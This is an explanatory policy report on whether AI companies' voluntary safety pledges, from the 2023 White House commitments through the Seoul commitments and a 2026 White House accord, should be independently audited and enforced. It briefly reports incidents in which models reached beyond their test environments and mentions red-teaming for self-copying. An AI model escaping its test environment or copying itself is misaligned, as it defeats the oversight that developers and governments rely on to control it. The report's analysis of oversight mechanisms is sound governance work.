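# Should AI companies' summit pledges be independently monitored and enforced?

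## What the companies promised and who was to check

Since July 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made safety promises to governments, first at the White House and then around international summits at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in New Delhi. In September 2026 six of them signed a further set with President Trump. Nearly all of these are voluntary pledges, meaning public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The pledges range from modest steps, such as publishing a model's known limits, to drastic ones, such as not building a model if its dangers prove unmanageable. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether outsiders should check on these promises and whether a public authority should be able to punish a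 breach.

People on all sides of that disagreement speak of "accountability", which can mean several different arrangements. In self-reporting, the company states whether it has kept its promise. In independent monitoring, people outside the company track what it does, usually by reading what it publishes. Verification is stricter, because an outsider tests the company's claim against evidence that the company does not control or has had to make available. A third-party audit is verification by an outside body that has agreed access to the company's systems, staff or records. Enforcement is a public authority's power to impose a penalty or an order when someone breaks an obligation.

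A pledge can come with any one of these and lack the rest. A campaign group may notice that a company never published a document it had promised, but have no way to test whether the documents it did publish are true. A law may let a regulator fine a company for failing to publish, while nobody checks what the company wrote. An American executive order of June 2026 allows for access without enforcement. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies may give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking, but the order gives the agencies no authority to approve or block a launch.

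### The White House, July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces in full. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the control of physical equipment and a model's ability to copy itself. They promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers a thief would need to run them), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to give users ways of recognising AI-generated sound and images. With each significant new model they would publish a report, which the industry now calls a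 model card or system card, covering the safety tests, the model's limits and the results of red-teaming. They also promised to support research into harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and to use their systems on problems like cancer and climate change.

The commitments were narrower than the list suggests. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the day of each release. If it refers to the day of release, a company would not have to report on a new model that is slightly less powerful than a rival's.

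In September 2023 the White House announced eight more signers (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) and described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The preamble to the commitments, which appears in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), calls them only a first step towards binding obligations and adds that the country would need new laws, oversight and enforcement.

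The 2023 commitments gave outsiders a role in examining the companies' models, but not in checking whether the companies did what they promised. Independent experts were to carry out some of the testing, according to the official fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and members of the public could earn rewards for finding flaws. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press story in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A commentary, *AI firms agree to voluntary guidelines*, likewise found no way in the agreement to determine whether companies had kept their promises.

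The commitments also do not specify how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model, as Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They do not require senior staff to see the results before deciding, or specify whether outside experts get the version about to be released or an earlier one that the company may still change. A company could therefore release a model despite disturbing test results without breaking its red-teaming promise.

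### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first international AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Beforehand, the government asked leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) introduces these areas, which include "responsible capability scaling", a scheme for managing risk as models grow more capable. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) reports that six companies had published answers by 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, ministers said the purpose was transparency and the exchange of good practice. The companies reported on themselves, under headings the government chose.

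On the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that included Mistral AI and xAI agreed a statement on testing, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Developers would devise and conduct safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluated frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with one another where they could do so safely. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to build the necessary skill, and its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

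A public body was now to examine the models directly, a real step from self-reporting towards verification. The wording is soft, though. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together and expressed a "shared ambition", but no company undertook in the statement to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and the statement contains no remedy if a developer fails to give access. Four developers agreed during the summit to open their systems for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which also cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to do so.

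### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. These commitments are the most detailed of the pledges, and later arguments about compliance are mostly about them. Sixteen organisations signed at first. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada. The signers also reaffirmed, nearly item for item, the eight White House commitments of the year before.

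The new promise was that each signer would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets out in eight numbered paragraphs what the framework should contain. The company should assess a model's risks across its life, including before release. It should set thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it must act, and give examples of situations it would regard as intolerable. It should explain how it will keep risks below those levels, for instance by altering the model's behaviour or securing the weights, and describe what it will do if a model still reaches a threshold.

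That last paragraph contains the pause pledge. In ordinary cases, a company continues with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below a threshold. "In the extreme", where the risk cannot be kept below that threshold, signers commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company might set its threshold at a model that could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The company chooses that wording, designs and runs the test, decides whether the result crosses the threshold, adds safeguards if it does, and judges whether those safeguards are enough. Thresholds should be set with input from trusted actors, including the company's home government "as appropriate", and risk assessments should take account of external evaluations "as appropriate". A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached,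 but doesn't specify who should assess it. Signers may change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons, so a company that loosens a threshold and explains why has arguably kept its pledge.

Two paragraphs near the end deal directly with outsiders. Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are implementing the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself whether an exception applies. It should still share the fuller details with trusted actors, such as its home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. Britain co-wrote the scheme, but none of the signers is headquartered there (Google DeepMind is in London, but the listed signer is Google), so the British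 government could ask for the fuller details only as some other kind of trusted actor.

Under Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, companies are to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. A third-party audit would examine adherence, but the companies have promised only an explanation. A company that writes "no outside party assesses our adherence" satisfies the paragraph as fully as one that opens its records to an auditor. At most, the clause helps readers tell which companies allow outside checks.

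Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made a stronger claim in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, saying the commitments ensured companies would provide "transparency and accountability" on their plans. The claim about transparency is fair, with the exceptions in paragraph VII. On accountability, the text commits the companies to building internal structures but gives no outsider the power to hold them to account. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the same press release, welcomed the pause pledge but thought that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

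### After Seoul: Paris and New Delhi

The companies' frameworks were due at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier, the British government added four companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, to its official page for the commitments, bringing the total to twenty. Two of the four were Chinese, and Zhipu.ai had until then been the only Chinese signatory, MLex (2025) reported; the ministry did not respond to its request for comment. This is the only update logged on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) since the page was first published. The log shows which companies had joined but not which had delivered a framework.

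Governments had planned a different sort of report for Paris. At the close of the Seoul meeting, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they looked forward to a new edition of a scientific report meant to give policymakers a common understanding of AI's risks. Such a report does not show whether a given company kept a given promise. On 7 February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, also launched a reporting tool, which several Seoul signers supported. Developers use it to report on their own safety work under a separate code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. The tool made these reports more uniform and so easier to compare, but the companies still supplied the answers.

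In July 2025, a member of the British parliament asked the government what it was doing to help ensure that the Seoul signers honoured their commitments. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all of them to stand by their agreements, and that the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had continuing discussions with all major developers about their frameworks. In the reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark mentioned no published assessment, no date and no consequence for a company that fell short. The private discussions may well have done some good, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

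The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces a shift in the summits' focus from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some policymakers thought the turn from governance to commerce began in Paris. The Indian government still obtained two new voluntary commitments from companies. Signers would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and would strengthen the testing of models in under-represented languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the signers, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

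Neither commitment addresses the thresholds or the pause pledge from Seoul. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed dangers up to and including loss of control, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad to see any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, rejected centralised oversight in his speech. No host government from Seoul to New Delhi appears to have published a record of which signers kept their promises, so any such record has had to come from outside government.

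### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both in 2023 and at Seoul, did not sign the accord.

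According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits under the accord. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into computer systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing. The fourth is a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the other three layers and sees that the company fixes the problems they find.

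This pledge goes much further on outside checking than the Seoul commitments, which only required a company to explain whether outsiders assessed its adherence. The company promises to bring in an outside auditor to examine its own controls as well as the model. But the company picks the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. The reported terms include no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government. They also include nothing like the pause pledge, so the company has not promised to hold the model back if the auditor finds the controls inadequate.

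The signers acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. For now, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come and get into these models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That remark fits awkwardly with the accord, which relies on outside auditors to do more or less that.

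The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House task force set up to handle the accord adopted a charter in October. On 3 December the task force agreed dates with the companies, with SpaceX now appearing in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on board review is looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance with the accord.

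These dates make one part of the accord easy to monitor, since anyone can ask on 1 January 2027 whether a company has named an auditor. The auditors' findings will be harder to monitor because the companies have agreed no date by which an audit must finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for two years and still have met the deadline. There is also no penalty for failing to hire an auditor.

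## The case for self-reporting, outside checks and legal enforcement

The Biden White House wanted legislation as well as its 2023 pledges. On the day of the announcement, Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff, told Axios (2023) that the government would need legislation to build up its expertise, to hold the companies accountable and "to hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". No such law existed, and Zients did not want to wait for one. He had learned from the government's mistakes in the early years of social media that "we've got to move fast". Three days later, Axios (2023) reported that lawmakers were sceptical of the pledges, but that getting a bipartisan bill to the president's desk would be extremely difficult.

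Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in a June interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that the government could not compel companies to tell the public, for example, what data went into their models, because Congress had never given it that power. It could use the Defense Production Act, a law meant for wartime, to make companies give the government detailed results of their safety tests, and Biden ordered this in October 2023. The administration relied on the pledges for disclosure to the public. Presidents can revoke such orders, and President Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025.

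Supporters also saw the pledges as a trial run for legislation. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people said that voluntary commitments let policymakers see how possible rules work in practice. The linguist Emily Bender gave Tech Brew (2023) a less flattering but compatible explanation, saying that the White House felt stymied by a split Congress and wanted to "look like they're doing something".

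If the pledges were prototypes for legislation, Congress has been slow to build on them. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Congress still had no consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. On the day of that month's White House accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The pledges may have taken some pressure off Congress, but the delay is weak evidence against the pledges because Congress was divided before the companies signed anything.

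### Self-policing as a policy

The Trump administration defends voluntary pledges as good policy in themselves. At the signing of the 2026 accord, the president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Earlier that day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

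The executives made a commercial argument. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "safety is how trust is earned", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported. A company whose model causes a disaster will lose customers, so it has its own reasons to prevent one. That incentive is weaker for failures that customers never hear about and for harms to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

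In December 2024, Buchanan had made a different case for what he called a "light touch". According to the transcript in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he argued that standards, usually non-regulatory ones, help a technology progress faster. Early railways had many accidents until the companies and the government worked out safety standards together, after which trains ran faster and crashed less. This is a good argument for standards but a poor one for leaving them voluntary, since Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on American railways in 1893.

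AI companies have sometimes supported regulation themselves. On the day of the 2023 announcement, Microsoft backed a "licensing regime for highly capable models", O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate hearing that it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements that included external testing before release. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, later reminded him of this in a letter.

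By September 2026 the industry's warnings had grown more urgent, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described them as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework that June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

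A company that wants regulation can still prefer rules that suit it. O'Brien and Miller found that some experts and smaller competitors were worried in 2023 that the rules under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could afford to comply. This is more an objection to badly designed law than to law in general, since legislators can exempt small developers. But it is a reason to look closely at any statute that the largest companies help to write.

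### Immature tests, trade secrets and ageing rules

One argument against early legislation is that a regulator may not yet know what it would be sensible to require. In 2024 Buchanan said that the American AI Safety Institute, a new government body, still had to "advance the science" of making AI systems safe. Its first guidance, due that July, would cover topics such as how to test whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, and the government would base its compulsory questions to companies on that guidance. If Congress had written tests into law before then, it might have locked in poor ones.

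Immature tests are also a problem for self-reporting. If nobody knows how to show that a model is safe, a company's statement that its model passed is weaker evidence of safety, and outsiders have more reason to examine how the company tested it. A law could require a company to disclose its methods and results without prescribing a particular test.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could help others make one, and a description of a company's defences could help a thief. OpenAI (2026) gives national security as a reason for forbidding current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, although employees can still make legally protected disclosures.

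This is a sound reason not to publish everything, but a company can show a government tester or an auditor what it cannot safely publish. Governments can also keep too much secret. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump about the voluntary review of new models that he had ordered in June. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but insisted that the government publish the review's standards and structure, partly because a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

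In a statement from ITIF (2023), a technology think tank, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued that companies and governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than legislators can pass laws. They are right about the speed, but the Seoul text allows the same flexibility, and a company can use it to weaken a promise as easily as to improve it.

### Sunak's homework argument

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, accepted much of the case against early regulation but still rejected self-reporting. He gave *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. He said that only the developers were testing AI for safety, that even they did not always know what their models might become able to do, and that competition gave them reasons to hurry. He concluded that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework", and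 added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

In the same passage Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Britain would instead learn to test models itself. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak now announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new kinds of model for dangers ranging from bias to the most extreme risks. At Bletchley, Sunak said that testing by the companies alone "must change" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

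This order is sensible because the institute would give the government the knowledge it needed to write good law, and in the meantime somebody other than the developer would look at the models. The weak point is that access is voluntary. Sunak boasted that companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access" to their models, but a government that relies on consent can examine only what they choose to share. Most of the developers that promised access at Bletchley had still not given it by the following April.

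Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise that nobody understood AI well enough to regulate it. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), he called it "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His point is stronger for familiar harms, such as discrimination in hiring, than for the abilities of models that nobody has yet built, which were Sunak's main concern. Unions and other experts complained that the light-touch approach failed to protect workers from exploitation, according to Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023). A laboratory that tests whether models can help with weapons would do little to prevent such exploitation.

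### Reputation as a penalty

People outside government can also check on companies, across borders and without a new law. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that companies had made their commitments to the public as well as to the president. They published lengthy reports with their major models, he said, so "everyone can hold the companies accountable for living up to their word". Independent watchdogs try to do this by comparing companies and publishing the results. A poor grade may embarrass a company in front of journalists, customers, investors and the researchers it wants to hire.

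Lawyers at Jenner & Block see a similar pressure behind the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026. They warn that a developer could face criticism if it declines to take part and its model later harms national security. A general counsel would probably give that warning some weight. But this pressure comes mostly after the harm, and only if people can trace the harm to the model.

The watchdogs themselves doubt how much reputational pressure can achieve. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for the AI Lab Watch project, told Transformer that the White House pledge to reward people who report flaws was too vague to be much use for judging companies. A company could exclude many problems with its models from the reward scheme and still arguably comply. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-rights group, complained that outsiders did not know what the companies were testing for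 or what they had found. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did not think anyone could rely on voluntary testing indefinitely: "Eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

### The argument for law

Advocates of regulation have mostly welcomed the pledges but argued that they are not enough. In July 2023, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Noteworthy*, 2023). Paul Barrett of New York University told VentureBeat that Congress had to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce the commitments. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by O'Brien and Miller that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on such pledges.

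At Seoul, Yoshua Bengio called the pledge "an important step forward" towards an international system of governance and also called for regulation, according to Computer Weekly. A law can bind developers that never signed the pledge, and it stays in force when a company's priorities or management change.

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi compared AI to medicine, telling TechTarget that it "would be laughable" for a government to rely on voluntary commitments as the only safeguard against dangerous drugs. The comparison works well for incentives, since drug makers also profit from selling early. It works less well for testing, because drug regulators can ask for well-understood clinical trials, while AI developers and governments are still working out what a convincing safety test looks like.

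Some commentators thought American law already gave the pledges force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and an article in Tech Policy Press argued that the White House commitments supported this authority. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, of the Hudson Institute, replied that Congress should pass a law if AI needed regulating, and that a judge might wonder how the FTC could enforce a voluntary agreement to which it was not a party. But the FTC need not be a party to an agreement to bring a deception case, which depends on whether a company misled its customers. The pledges' vague wording is a bigger obstacle, because it would be hard to prove that a company deceived anyone about a promise it could satisfy in several ways.

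Companies may find a law more attractive if it also limits what the government can demand of them. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's model Fable offline on national security grounds days after its release, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). A Brookings article describes the export-control power the government used as an opaque "kill switch" and urges Congress to limit it as part of a new federal AI law. Without a statute, a company may face a sudden order under rules written for another purpose. A good statute would tell it in advance what the government could demand and give it grounds to object if officials went further.

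Legal enforcement could also weaken the promises companies make. A company that can be fined for crossing its own threshold has a reason to set it so high that it will never cross it, or to define it so loosely that nobody can tell whether it has. The same company might promise more under a voluntary scheme. Legislators can guard against this by setting the thresholds themselves, but then they again face the problems of immature tests and rules that become outdated.

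### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul pledges, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that self-reporting could not be relied on (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Eleven were from OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Bengio and two other prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

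The signers wrote that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies had only "weak obligations" to share some of this with governments, no obligation to share it with civil society, and strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Without that oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold a company to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the company. The signers added that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much because it covers illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

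An employee may have legal protection for revealing that a company has broken a law, but may have none for revealing that it has broken a voluntary summit pledge, because breaking the pledge is not an offence. A law could therefore encourage employees to disclose more about a company's conduct, even if the regulator never imposed a fine.

The signers asked the companies to commit to four principles:

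- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding financial benefits that an employee had already earned.
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protected trade secrets.
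- It would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

The first request came shortly after Altman had to retreat from an OpenAI policy that threatened to claw back share grants from departing employees who would not cooperate, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other processes had failed.

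All four requests are for new voluntary commitments, although the signers' argument supports a statute. If companies have strong incentives to avoid oversight, they also have incentives to weaken a promise about whistleblowers.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and to a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. It also promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to the fuller statement printed by Android Authority (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that OpenAI had already said it was removing some of the more onerous language from its exit agreements. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios.

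In July 2024, news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint alleging that the company's agreements were illegal and could penalise people who went to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that it had made "important changes" to its departure process, according to Whistleblower Network News. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to the company, citing the open letter and expressing concern that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures.

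In January 2026 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. This meets part of what the signers asked for. But OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee-relations and security teams handle hotline reports of possible violations, and the announcement mentions no independent organisation staff could turn to.

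### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show considerable support for legal requirements, though the level depends on the question. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported on a survey of 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels. The institute, an advocacy group, asked respondents to choose between "required" and "voluntary" government review of the most capable models before release. They chose required review by 65% to 22%, with 13% unsure. Among voters under 35, only 50% chose it.

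The institute found 59% to 78% support across eight questions on federal oversight. Support was highest when respondents chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The wording of that question favored mandatory standards, because that option mentioned guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, while the other placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

A week later, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults at its own expense. In its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported and 11% opposed a rule that outside evaluators must review a company's most powerful systems before the company deploys them. The question offered no competing option and mentioned no drawbacks, which tends to raise agreement. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not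 familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

University of Maryland researchers tried to address this lack of familiarity by briefing people first. In the summer of 2025 they gave 1,202 adults, also from opt-in panels, arguments for and against proposals, after experts on each side had reviewed the arguments. The Program for Public Consultation published the results in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that private companies can address risks faster than government. Even so, 79% favoured making AI programs "pass a government test before they can be put into use". The question was about programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, so the result is only indirect evidence on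 frontier models.

The poll results are not entirely consistent. Fox News found views divided on whether Congress or the technology industry should oversee AI, with women and younger voters leaning towards the industry. People may support a required safety test but still distrust Congress to oversee AI. On the whole, the polls suggest that a mandatory rule would be popular with voters in both parties. They cannot show that it would work, or how much voters would give up for it.

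Answering three factual questions would narrow the rest of the disagreement. Do companies keep promises that nobody can enforce? Can outsiders verify a company's reports when the company holds most of the evidence? And when a promise becomes law, do companies take it more seriously, or rewrite it so cautiously that it commits them to little?

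## Whether companies have kept their promises

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from people reading what the companies publish. This is a good way to check promises to publish something, such as a model card or a safety framework, but it is much less reliable for promises about conduct inside a company, such as guarding model weights, because a company can do the work without describing it or describe work it has not done.

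### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, is the most detailed check of the 2023 pledges. They scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

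OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was about 53%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is arithmetically impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none earned full marks.)

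A company that scored zero for weight security may still guard its weights. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and security is a fair reason for silence. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so other companies could probably have disclosed more. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws. Silence is harder to excuse there, because a reward scheme is of little use if outsiders do not know about it.

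Some of the scores are generous. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that don't make models for generating them earned the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did things that undermined them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

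The companies sometimes judged themselves even more generously. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they took the commitment to require sharing more than was already public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI Safety Institute access to their models.

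The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies would do that anyway to attract customers. The seven original signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

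For the first anniversary of the pledges, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signers, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her 2024 article found more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and reporting to the public. Their own findings largely agree with hers. But both checks rely on the companies' descriptions of themselves, so a company that misdescribed its practices could mislead both.

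### Testing before release

The access that developers promised at Bletchley was slow to arrive, but by the end of 2024 at least two companies had given governments early access to important models. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results. Those results do not show whether companies withheld other models, or whether the institutes had enough time to test the ones they received.

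The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the leading companies had partnerships with outside testers by mid-2026, but the experts who graded the companies doubted that the testing was fully independent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. OpenAI also disclosed that its outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Testing at that stage can still inform a release decision, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the company's own use of the model. These findings concern outside testers in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the British institute's access.

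### Who published a safety framework

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, released its assessment nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen original signers had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

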